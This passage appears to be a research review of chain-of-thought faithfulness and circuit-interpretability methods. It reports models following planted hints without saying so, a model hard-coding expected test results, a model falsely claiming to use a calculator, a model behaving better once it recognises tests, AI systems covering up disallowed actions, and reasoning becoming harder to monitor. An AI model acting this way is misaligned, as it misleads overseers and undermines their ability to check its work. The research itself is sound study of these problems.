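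The two studies agree that reasoning models reuse much of what their base models compute. Their findings on distillation are also compatible. Steering recovers little in distilled models, whereas Hu and colleagues trace hesitation in one such model to base-model computation, but hesitation involves only 2.5% of that model's adapter features. The other features are changes spread across language and technical content, which 15 vectors could hardly reproduce.

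Both studies also cover Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B. For this pair, steering recovers only about a fifth of the gap, while adapters nearly match QwQ's accuracy. The comparison is uneven because the adapters have about a million features and use QwQ's own attention. Still, it shows that steering can recover little simply because training made too many changes for a few vectors to capture, whether or not any of those changes is a new ability. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery may be due to their vectors. The adapters can't settle whether training added new abilities either, because they show where the computation changed but not whether the base model already represented the concepts involved. A useful next test would be to train an adapter for an Open-Reasoner-Zero model. If reinforcement learning mostly changes when a model uses its existing abilities, most of the adapter's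 features should help trigger those abilities, and relatively few should concern subject matter.

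## Whether the written steps are the ones the answer depends on

A model can write sentences that look like reasoning but contribute little to its answer, as Hu and colleagues found when they removed the features behind "Wait" and similar words.

A chain of thought is faithful if the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. This is a causal claim, meaning that the prompt should influence the answer only through the written chain. Grading the steps for correctness doesn't show whether a chain is faithful, because an unfaithful chain can be correct and persuasive, and a faithful one can contain mistakes.

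### Paths around the chain

In May 2026, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, turned this claim into three conditions. They call the prompt P, the chain C and the answer A. In faithful reasoning, whatever in the prompt matters to the answer travels along P → C → A, while a shortcut runs straight from P to A. The conditions are

- sufficiency: H(A | C) is low
- completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0
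- necessity: changing C changes A.

H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the chain. It is 2 bits if the chain leaves four options equally likely, and 0 if the chain leaves only one. I(P; A | C) is how much also knowing the prompt would reduce that uncertainty.

A chain can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary. Suppose a model copies its answer from a hint and then writes a calculation that ends in the same number. The chain is sufficient because a reader could predict the answer from it, but it isn't necessary if the model would give the same answer after a different calculation. Establishing necessity requires changing the chain and observing the answer, so reading transcripts isn't enough.

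To estimate sufficiency, Jia and colleagues have a separate model read the chain and measure its uncertainty about the answer. For the other two conditions, they stop the answer's tokens from attending to either the prompt or the chain and compare the resulting probabilities with the normal ones:

shortcut = D_KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C)), and necessity = D_KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P)).

For example, if a model normally gives "yes" a probability of 90%, and this drops to 50% when the answer can't attend to the prompt, the shortcut score is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

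This kind of masking does not isolate the effect of the written words, because the vectors at the chain's positions still contain information that the model gathered from the prompt while writing. If a hint reaches the answer through those vectors but never appears in the words, the test counts it as having passed through the chain.

Jia and colleagues also use gradients. They measure how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each token's embedding, then compute the prompt's and the chain's shares of the total. If the sensitivities add up to 2 for the prompt, 7 for the chain and 1 for the answer, the shares are 0.2 and 0.7. Since these are sums over tokens, a longer chain could get a larger share just because of its length.

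A validation test of the scores compared Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on difficult science questions where a planted hint had changed the model's answer. According to four language models used as judges, Qwen's chains acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient scores also rated Qwen as more faithful, but the masking score for necessity rated DeepSeek as more faithful. With only two models to rank, a score unrelated to faithfulness would get the order right half the time, so this is weak evidence for preferring gradients.

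The training experiments are more informative because they change the hint itself. Jia and colleagues trained a small Gemma 3 model on arithmetic problems with a hint such as "A Stanford professor guessed 12", which was correct 75% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to follow the hint, mostly without mentioning it. The researchers then altered the hint in either the prompt or the chain of thought and compared how far each change shifted the answer. As training went on, the prompt influenced the answer more than the chain did, by a growing margin. When only the chain's tokens contributed directly to the weight updates, the chain had about as much influence as the prompt or more, and the model mentioned the hint much more often.

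This modified training made shortcuts more visible but did not necessarily prevent them. On a code-repair task, a larger Gemma model still learned to hard-code the expected test results, but its chains included this more often. A Qwen model trained on maths problems without hints followed wrong hints about as often as its ordinarily trained counterpart, but its reliance on them was more visible in its chains.

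Planted hints also give a rough estimate of how often existing models leave out an influence on their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The rates depend partly on what counts as acknowledgement, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

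### A value calculated, invented or fitted to a hint

If a model uses a hint without mentioning it, we know that its written chain leaves something out, but not how it produced the steps it did write. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare three written steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In each case, the model had to work out an intermediate value to reach its answer.

| | Calculated | Invented | Worked backwards |
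|---|---|---|---|
| Value needed | √0.64 | cos(23423) | cos(23423) |
| Hint from the user | None | None | The final answer is 4 |
| Main influences on the written value | Features for the square root of 64 | No visible calculation | The user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 |

In the first case, the graph shows the model finding the square root of 64 and using it to write 0.8, which matches the text. In the second, Haiku writes that it used a calculator, which it doesn't have, and the graph suggests that it guessed. In the third, it writes 0.8 as the cosine because 5 × 0.8 gives the user's answer. Suppressing the features on this path from the user's answer back to 0.8 made the model less likely to write the 8.

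The written steps look equally plausible in all three cases, but the graphs differ in where the value comes from. The evidence is strongest for the backward route, because the researchers could identify it and then disrupt it. The graph for the second case shows no calculation, but this is weaker evidence because the transcoder may have missed a rough one.

The backward case could meet all three of Jia and colleagues' conditions. The hint influences the written 0.8, which may then lead to the answer 4, so the information travels through the chain. A reader who knows that the model will multiply 0.8 by 5 would learn little more about the answer from the prompt. But the chain's account of where 0.8 came from is false. A complete test of faithfulness therefore has to cover the causes of each written step as well as its effect on the answer.

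### Which sentences change the outcome

Attribution graphs are too fine-grained for whole reasoning chains, so Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used the sentence as the unit of analysis in *Thought Anchors*. They studied one correct and one incorrect chain from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B for each of ten maths problems, which the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

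A simple way to measure a sentence's importance is to interrupt the model before and after it, force an immediate answer each time, and compare the answers. By this measure, calculations matter most. But a calculation may follow inevitably from an earlier decision, and that decision looks unimportant if the model still can't answer right after making it.

Resampling avoids this problem by letting the model finish. Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations from just before a sentence S, in which the model wrote some other sentence T in its place, and 100 from just after S. They kept only continuations in which T differed in meaning from S, and computed

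importance(S) = D_KL(p(answer | T, where T differs from S) ‖ p(answer | S)).

Planning and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, scored higher than calculations or recalled facts. In one example, the model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20, overlooking that the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. At sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal, which eventually gave 419,430 and the correct answer of 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not show the rise, because the model had only decided on the conversion and hadn't carried it out.

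A second method looks for sentences that the model attends to when processing later text. Some attention heads, which Bogdan and colleagues call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads tended to focus on the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, but the correlation among randomly chosen heads was already 0.45. Removing receiver heads reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. Like resampling, this method ranked sentences expressing planning or uncertainty as more important than calculations.

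The third method blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how much the predictions for each later sentence change. It is meant to isolate direct effects, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through intermediate sentences. In the base-16 example, it linked the early 20-bit answer to the sentence describing its conflict with 19, and linked both to the eventual explanation of the mistake.

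The methods agree only modestly, though Bogdan and colleagues emphasise the agreement. The rank correlation with resampling is 0.22 for the attention method and 0.20 for masking, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because resampling is noisy and the methods measure different kinds of influence. Still, someone using only one method would often pick different sentences from someone using another. Receiver heads are also sensitive to a sentence's position in the chain, and masking gives the model inputs unlike those it normally processes.

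### Important steps are hard to recognise

Developers often use language models to judge written reasoning step by step. In September 2026, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether such judges can tell which steps matter. They define a step's importance as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

advantage = P(original answer | text up to and including the step) − P(original answer | text before the step).

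In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote, in similar words, that it might have made an error. The first step had an advantage of zero. The second uncovered a sign error and raised the probability of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%.

The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 180 maths problems, with 50 continuations from every step. The researchers called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. For the smallest model, with its extended reasoning mode off, fewer than 2% of steps in the main test set were consequential.

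They then asked language models to find these steps from the text, and trained models, called critics, for this task. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. The ceiling is an estimate of how well the measurements themselves would do, given their noise.

| | Chains ending in a correct answer | Chains ending in an incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
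| Random ranking | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Trained critics | 0.065–0.10 | 0.28–0.30 |
| Ceiling | 0.51–0.64 | about 0.6 |

Without special training, even the best judge scored only about one-ninth of the ceiling. The critics did much better on incorrect chains, but Du and colleagues suspect this is partly because the step that matters there is often the final answer, which is easy to spot. On correct chains, where the important steps are those that helped solve the problem, the critics recovered little of the signal, and making them larger hardly helped.

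Advantage measures whether a step changed the expected outcome, but faithfulness requires that the model used the step. An answer can depend on a step that has low advantage. Suppose a model always works out a necessary subexpression correctly, whichever sentence it starts from. Writing the subexpression doesn't change the probability of a correct answer, because the model was certain to write it anyway, but a wrong value could still make the answer wrong.

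Du and colleagues also found that with the reasoning mode on, 61% of the smallest model's chains were likely to end correctly from the first step, up from 24% with it off. They take this to mean that the model has effectively solved more problems before it begins to write. But their continuations include all the reasoning that follows, so the model may instead have become more reliable at working out the answer in text.

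Planting a cue gives clearer evidence that a model can reach its answer without relying on the written steps. The researchers asked the smallest model, with reasoning mode on, to judge 100 people's behaviour in everyday conflicts. Without a cue, 58% of its chains contained a consequential step. With a cue suggesting a verdict, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the cue 95% of the time. In most of the chains with a cue, no step changed the likely verdict, not even a step that mentioned the cue.

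### Answers settled before the chain ends

To find out whether a model has settled on an answer partway through its written reasoning, a researcher has to read its activations or cut the reasoning short. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did both with DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes to predict the final answer from activations during the reasoning, made the models answer early, and compared both methods with a monitor that reads the written reasoning.

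On MMLU, whose exam questions often require only recall, the probes could identify the final answer long before the monitor could. The model was already confident in its answer but kept writing as if it were undecided, which Boppana and colleagues call performative reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, whose graduate-level science questions take several steps, they found much more evidence that the model was still working out its answer as it wrote.

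A successful probe shows that the answer is present in the model's activations, but it doesn't show that the later text is unnecessary. Ending the chain once the probe is confident gives stronger evidence. This saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and up to 30% on the harder GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. Most of the text on the MMLU questions was therefore unnecessary for the answer, though the model may have needed the part before the cut.

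Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden insights occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes detected a large change in the model's expected answer. They conclude that such sentences reflect real uncertainty. Hu and colleagues' example of a "Wait" that did not depend on the proposed answer does not rule this out, because a response that contains a real change of mind may also contain unrelated hesitation, and they traced only one prediction in a different model. Measuring the change at each "Wait", instead of once per response, would help show which ones reflect real uncertainty.

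### Comparing internal and written reasoning directly

Some researchers have tried to detect unfaithful chains automatically by comparing the text with the model's internal activity. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, May 2026) introduced one such detector. It is based on the assumption that internal and written reasoning have a similar structure in a faithful chain and diverge in an unfaithful one.

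For each sentence, the detector selects a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed the sentence or what followed. It builds an attribution graph from these tokens, and a neural network compresses the graph into one vector, the "internal" version of the sentence. The "external" version is the average of the model's layer 15 activations over the same words. The detector then links the sentences in each version by their order and similarity, and measures the distance between the two resulting diagrams. Training on labelled chains makes this distance small for faithful chains and large for unfaithful ones.

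The method makes a less direct comparison than its name suggests. Both versions come from the model's activations, and the attribution graphs explain tokens in the written sentences, not the final answer. The graphs may show how the model produced a sentence, but they can't establish whether the answer depended on it. Training also shapes the distance to match the labels, so a large distance does not independently measure disagreement.

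In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues used the Jacobian lens instead, in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. Their method, VERITAS, follows the model's activations across its layers and five stages of the chain. It averages the difference in activations between faithful and unfaithful chains for the same question, then finds the words whose lens directions best match that difference. For a new chain, it records which of these words are active, where they are active, and how their activity changes between neighbouring layers and stages. A linear classifier uses these measurements to judge whether the chain is faithful.

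Both detectors were built for FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of chains about logic (LogiQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), algebra (AQuA) and biomedicine (HLE-Bio). Wang and colleagues also used BonaFide, which contains chains whose final answer follows a misleading hint. The table gives ordinary accuracy for the circuit method and balanced accuracy for VERITAS with activations from Qwen3-4B. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on faithful and unfaithful chains, so guessing scores 50%. "Best baseline" is the highest score by any other method in the same paper.

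| Dataset | Faithful chains | Circuit method | Best baseline | VERITAS | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 68% | 69.0% | 57.5% | 71.9% | 70.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 72% | 78.0% | 68.0% | 76.8% | 72.6% |
| AQuA | 77% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 76.5% | 73.0% |
| HLE-Bio | 60% | 78.0% | 70.2% | 64.1% | 55.2% |
| BonaFide | 12.5% | – | – | 85.2% | 81.9% |

The circuit method beats its baselines, but on AQuA and LogiQA it is about as accurate as calling every chain faithful. That would be right 77% of the time on AQuA and 68% on LogiQA. Those percentages cover chains from four models, while Shen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, whose share of faithful chains may differ. One of their baselines, the graph classifier that Zhao and colleagues built to grade steps for correctness, ran out of memory on two of the four datasets.

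VERITAS avoids this problem by using balanced accuracy, but its lead over the best baseline is only one point on LogiQA and three to nine points elsewhere. The headline gain of 28.4% is over language models used as judges, which had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a stronger judge might narrow the gap.

A more basic problem is that VERITAS usually doesn't examine the model that wrote the chain. Wang and colleagues feed each finished chain to Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.1 8B and read that model's activations. The chains in FaithCoT-Bench come from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the Qwen3 results never use the original model's activations. A model reading a GPT-4o-mini chain can detect a gap in the argument, but it has no access to what GPT-4o-mini computed and left out. VERITAS may be useful for analysing text, but these results don't show that it can recover the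 original model's hidden reasoning.

The labels have a similar limitation. FaithCoT-Bench takes its ground truth from expert annotators, who looked for signs such as a justification invented after the answer or steps unconnected to the conclusion. The annotators agreed closely, but they couldn't see the model's computation either, and Du and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that the text shows which steps mattered. BonaFide counts a chain as faithful if it acknowledges the hint that its answer follows. This is closer to a causal test because the researchers planted the hint, but it covers only one kind of omission and doesn't show whether the answer depended on the other steps.

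VERITAS associates words such as "text", "provided", "statement" and "assess" with faithful chains. These words could reflect careful use of the evidence, or just a style of writing that annotators tend to trust. Adding them to unfaithful chains would help show which explanation is right, as a similar test did for supposed reasoning features.

### Newer models need to write less

Whether written reasoning is reliable matters more now that newer models can do more without it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites a similar concern from OpenAI, which found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitorability is how well an observer can identify what a model is doing,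 such as whether an action will cause harm. A decline in monitorability is consistent with more silent reasoning, but could have other causes.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tracked models' ability to solve problems without a chain of thought and to control what the chain contains. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. Models that are better at predicting text before any further training tend to reason better without a chain, and some changes in architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the chain. The researchers expect that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

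An important reason to trust a model's written steps is that it couldn't have reached the answer without them. That reason is weaker if the model can solve the problem silently, though it may still use the steps when it writes them. A model that can keep more intermediate results in its activations has less need to write them down. Conversely, writing out the steps seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less dependent on the J-space in maths problems.

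Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises monitoring that reads activations directly. Lindsey wants such tools to catch misaligned behaviour that doesn't appear in what a model writes. Shen, Wang and their colleagues have not yet shown that their detectors can do this, because they trained them on labels that people or other models could assign by reading the prompt and the chain of thought.

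## Checking the methods against known mechanisms

Probes, SAEs and attribution graphs are hard to check, as are detectors for unfaithful reasoning, because we don't know the steps an ordinary language model actually carries out. A proposed chain of steps can therefore pass every intervention test and still be wrong. To get a known mechanism to check against, researchers either build a transformer by hand or train one small enough to work out in detail.

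### Transformers with a written-in algorithm

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention and MLPs can do. To check whether the brackets in a string balance, for example, a program could count the opening and closing brackets up to each position and compare the two counts. The compiler gives each intermediate result its own place in the residual stream. A researcher therefore knows where the number of opening brackets is stored, which layer computes it and which layer uses it, and can check the results of a probe or a circuit-finding method against the program.

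Unlike trained models, compiled models contain only the program, and their intermediate results don't normally overlap, so a method that works on them can still fail on a trained model. The networks in InterpBench (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) learn by gradient descent, but the training also pushes them to respond to interventions as a specified algorithm would. Their weights look more natural than compiled ones and their mechanism is still known, although each network is small and performs a single task.

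### Finding a path through a tree

Nobody chooses the algorithm that a trained model learns. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer to find paths in binary trees, where each node has at most two children. The prompt lists the tree's connections in random order and names a goal and the root. The model writes the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. It found the correct path in more than 99% of trees that were not in its training data.

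Suppose the connections are 1→2, 1→3, 3→4, 3→6 and 4→5, and the goal is 5. After writing the root, 1, the model has to choose between 2 and 3, and neither connection shows which branch leads to 5. Working backwards from the goal avoids the choice, because every node has only one parent. The model does it like this:

1. The first layer joins the two ends of each connection. At the position of the 4 in "3→4", the attention head copies in the 3, so a single vector now holds both parent and child.
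2. The model copies the goal, 5, to the last position, where it will predict the next node.
3. The next head attends to the connection that ends in 5 and copies its parent, 4, to the last position. The head in the layer above does the same for 4 and retrieves 3. One layer further up, the parent of 3 turns out to be 1, which is where the path currently stands.
4. The climb went through 3 just before it arrived at 1, so the model writes 3.

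Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads in the third step deduction heads. Each layer climbs one level, so six layers can't reach a very distant goal this way. Although the task has one obvious solution, the model learned two supplements to this main algorithm. For longer paths, it also climbs from other nodes at the same time, stores the results at token positions it doesn't otherwise need, and merges the partial paths in later layers. A separate heuristic looks one step ahead and favours children that aren't dead ends.

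Some of the evidence was correlational. For instance, a linear probe could find the parent at the child's position after the first layer. The researchers tested the explanation causally with causal scrubbing, which replaces an activation with one from another prompt that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the vector at some layer holds only the information that the climb has reached node 3, then a vector from a prompt with a different tree, where the climb has also reached node 3, should work in its place. If the vector also contains something else that the model needs, accuracy should fall. The results supported the backward-chaining account.

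This model does reason internally in steps, one layer after another. It writes the path from the root to the goal, but it computes each node by working from the goal back towards the root. Although every written step is correct, anyone who took the text as a record of the computation would get the direction wrong. It is unclear whether large models do anything similar. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that Llama 3.1 uses more of its depth when a question has more hops.

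### Several explanations that fit equally well

More than one explanation of a network's behavior can pass the same tests. This is called the identifiability problem, and it can occur with only four hidden units. Suppose a network must output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1. It computes h₁ − h₂ + h₃ + h₄ from its hidden units and outputs 1 if the total is above 0.75.

| a, b | h₁ (at least one) | h₂ (both) | h₃ (only a) | h₄ (only b) | Total | h₁ − h₂ | h₃ + h₄ |
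|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we keep h₁ and h₂ and set the other two units to zero, the network still gets every answer right, and its algorithm appears to be "at least one, but not both". If we keep only h₃ and h₄ instead, it also gets every answer right, but the algorithm appears to be "only a, or only b". The two circuits have the same size and accuracy but share no units. Setting the removed units to their averages instead of zero doesn't distinguish them either. Yet only the first algorithm computes "both" as an intermediate result.

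Setting h₁ to 0 in the intact network lowers the total for (1, 0) from 2 to 1 but leaves the answer unchanged. If the first circuit were the only route, the answer would change, so this extra experiment reveals a second route. The choice of test inputs also matters, because if a and b are never both 1 in the test data, h₁ alone gets a perfect score and the data can't distinguish "at least one" from "exactly one".

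Trained networks have the same problem, as Méloux and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained small networks on simple logic functions so that they could search them exhaustively. They tried finding a circuit first and then interpreting it, and they also tried starting with a candidate algorithm and looking for parts of the network that respond to interventions as the algorithm predicts. Both strategies produced several acceptable answers. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, summarise the result as a many-to-many relationship between algorithms and circuits.

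Similarly, a perfect score for a circuit that goes from the song to Stevie Wonder to Lula would not be evidence against a memorised shortcut directly from the song to Lula.

### The score depends on the ablation

To score a circuit, a researcher has to replace the activations outside it, and the score can depend on the replacement values. If the network's threshold in the example above is lowered from 0.75 to 0.4, the intact network behaves exactly as before, since its total is always 0 or 2. The circuit of h₁ and h₂ is still 100% accurate when h₃ and h₄ are set to zero. Setting h₃ and h₄ to their averages of 0.25 leaves the circuit itself unchanged but adds 0.5 to every total, so the circuit always answers 1 and its accuracy drops to 50%.

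Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that scores for circuits in real language models are also highly sensitive to such choices. They argue that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. For example, the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" should end in "Mary". If the activations outside the circuit are replaced with ones from similar sentences with other names, they can still indicate that a name should come next, and the circuit only has to select the right one. If they are replaced with zeros, the circuit also has to supply the information that a name is needed. A faithfulness of 80% is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the ablation.

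### How SAE features did on a shared benchmark

There are so many possible tests that a method's developers can easily pick one that favors it. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), compares methods using the same tasks, models and metrics. In the half of the benchmark that tests how well methods find circuits, the best were those that use gradients to estimate the effect of each component or connection, and those that train a mask to decide which ones to keep.

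The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a particular intermediate variable inside a hidden vector. In two-digit addition, this could be whether the ones column carries a 1. The method selects the part of the vector that should represent the carry, and the benchmark checks whether patching in that part from another sum changes the answer as it should.

Distributed alignment search, which trains directions to produce the desired effect, did best. SAE features did no better than neurons, meaning the individual entries of the hidden vector. It isn't very surprising that SAE features did worse than a method trained on the variable itself. Their failure to beat neurons is a worse result, since the purpose of an SAE is to find better units than those. The better reason to use SAEs is still to suggest new hypotheses, which the benchmark wasn't built to test.

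### When the better circuit gets the lower score

Most work on finding circuits assumes that a better search will find better circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ask whether the usual score would recognise a better circuit if the search found one. They compare pairs of circuits of equal size. One measure is faithfulness,

F = −(average KL divergence between the intact model's output and the circuit's),

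on 100 prompts. The other, Q, is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model on 100 different prompts. For one task, which asks for a year later than a given one, Q is instead how often the circuit's answer is late enough. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher Q has the lower F. For example, circuit B might agree with the model on 95% of prompts and circuit W on 90%, while F is −0.3 for B and −0.2 for W. Anyone choosing by faithfulness would pick W. Geng and colleagues call this mismatch between what the score rewards and what recovery requires an objective-level recovery gap.

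The researchers used ten InterpBench networks with known mechanisms and four language-model tasks whose circuits other researchers had worked out by hand, three of them in GPT-2 Small. In the first experiment, they made rival circuits without a search method, by swapping between one component and 75% of the components in the known circuit for others. When they replaced the activations in the rest of the model with activations from other prompts, which is called resampling, ranking by faithfulness put between 4% and 8% of pairs of rivals in the wrong order on the four language-model tasks. On the year task, the error rate rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% when they used zeros instead.

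They then compared the circuits that four automated methods found on the language-model tasks. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates each connection's effect from gradients, and EAP-IG refines the estimate by integrating the gradients. ACDC removes connections one by one, and Edge-SP trains a mask.

| Method | Misranked, resampling | Misranked, averages | Misranked, zeros | Average loss in Q, resampling |
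|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

With zeros, the faithfulness score is not much better than chance at choosing between circuits from the same method, since tossing a coin would misrank at most half the pairs. Two other common scores, based on differences in logits and in probabilities, had similar problems.

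The errors in the resampling column are less serious than they look. The average loss there is at most two points, or two prompts out of 100, so many of these errors are choices between nearly equal circuits. Some disagreement between F and Q is also legitimate, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, because F depends on the whole distribution and Q only on the top answer. The losses can be much larger with zero ablation. On one InterpBench task, zero ablation ranked an altered circuit above the known mechanism in 72% of comparisons, and those altered circuits scored 61 points lower on Q on average. But Q itself always uses resampling, so a researcher who trusted zero ablation could object that the two ablations simply disagree and that there is no special reason to trust Q. The best answer to that objection is that the known mechanisms score at least 97% on Q.

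Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to context distortion. Ablating the rest of the model changes the inputs that the circuit's own components receive, so a circuit can rank higher because it performs well on altered inputs rather than because it matches the original computation. They tested this on 100 misranked pairs by restoring some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 random selections per pair. For 96 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking, and the correction held on new prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of signals, typically the inputs to a single component, was enough.

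This is good evidence that the altered context contributes to the errors. But with 50 attempts per pair, some selections might reverse almost any close ranking. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often it reverses a correct ranking. The restored signals may also give a circuit information it couldn't have computed itself, so restoration can't serve as a better score. Geng and colleagues leave open how to isolate a circuit without distorting its inputs.

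Their results also illustrate the identifiability problem. On seven of the ten InterpBench tasks, EAP-IG found between 25 and 30 different circuits, all the same size as the known mechanism, and their agreement with the model averaged 100%. Since these circuits all differ from one another, at most one per task can be identical to the known mechanism.

### When two descriptions are the same mechanism

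Thirty different circuits don't necessarily give thirty different explanations. To make the InterpBench mechanisms comparable with the others, Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing connection of each component, which expanded one circuit from 30 connections to 587. Many of those connections probably have little effect, so exchanging them for others would produce a different circuit that performs the same computation.

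Sun and Toneva propose a principle for deciding such cases. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they approximate the comparison. They make variants of a model by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the algorithm. They then check whether the model's internal vectors are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of a second model. If both models use the same algorithm, each should win about half the time. The score, called congruity, is

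1 − |s/n − 1|,

where s is the number of times a model's own variant was at least as close, over n rounds with two comparisons each. If the variant wins 120 of 200 comparisons in 100 rounds, congruity is 0.8. If it wins all 200, congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on networks whose algorithms were known. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and generated 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers hardly distinguish them. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

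The method also separated two families of language models on the "John and Mary" task. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for it and Pythia models another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could analyse a small model and apply the result to an equivalent large one. But to make the variants, Sun and Toneva had to know which components lie outside the circuit. They took this from the earlier studies, so an error in those circuits would carry over into the comparison.

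So only some of the apparent ambiguity in interpretability is harmless. Sun and Toneva define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of detail, and conclude that equivalence is not well defined without one. In the four-unit network, the two circuits are equivalent at the level of answers but differ at the level of intermediate results, because only one of them computes "both". They are therefore still competing explanations for anyone who wants to know which steps the model took.

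### Whether complete decomposition is worth pursuing

If researchers could break a model down completely into understandable parts, most of these problems would shrink, because no second route would remain hidden. This was the field's main ambition for years, but two of its leading teams have since turned to other work.

Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, where Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach. The obstacles they list include SAE errors that show no sign of disappearing, self-repair after ablations, and models that now work through long chains of thought and tool calls. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, without knowing what a somewhat lower error would be useful for. It learned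 more from trying to use SAEs. For example, the researchers' prediction that classifiers built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data turned out to be mostly false.

Nanda and colleagues now start from a practical problem and try the simplest method first. Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Nanda and colleagues point out that side effects of the intervention are difficult to rule out, so practical work also faces problems of evidence. Researchers can still check methods against a known answer by training a hidden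 goal into a model and seeing whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it. This tests whether a method leads to the right conclusion, but not whether it identifies the right mechanism.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. According to Lindsey, it had mainly focused on a long-term programme to break models down into interpretable components and describe how they interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at several levels of abstraction. This is partly because Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up disallowed actions. When that happens, investigators need to find out what led to a particular decision and can't wait for a complete theory.

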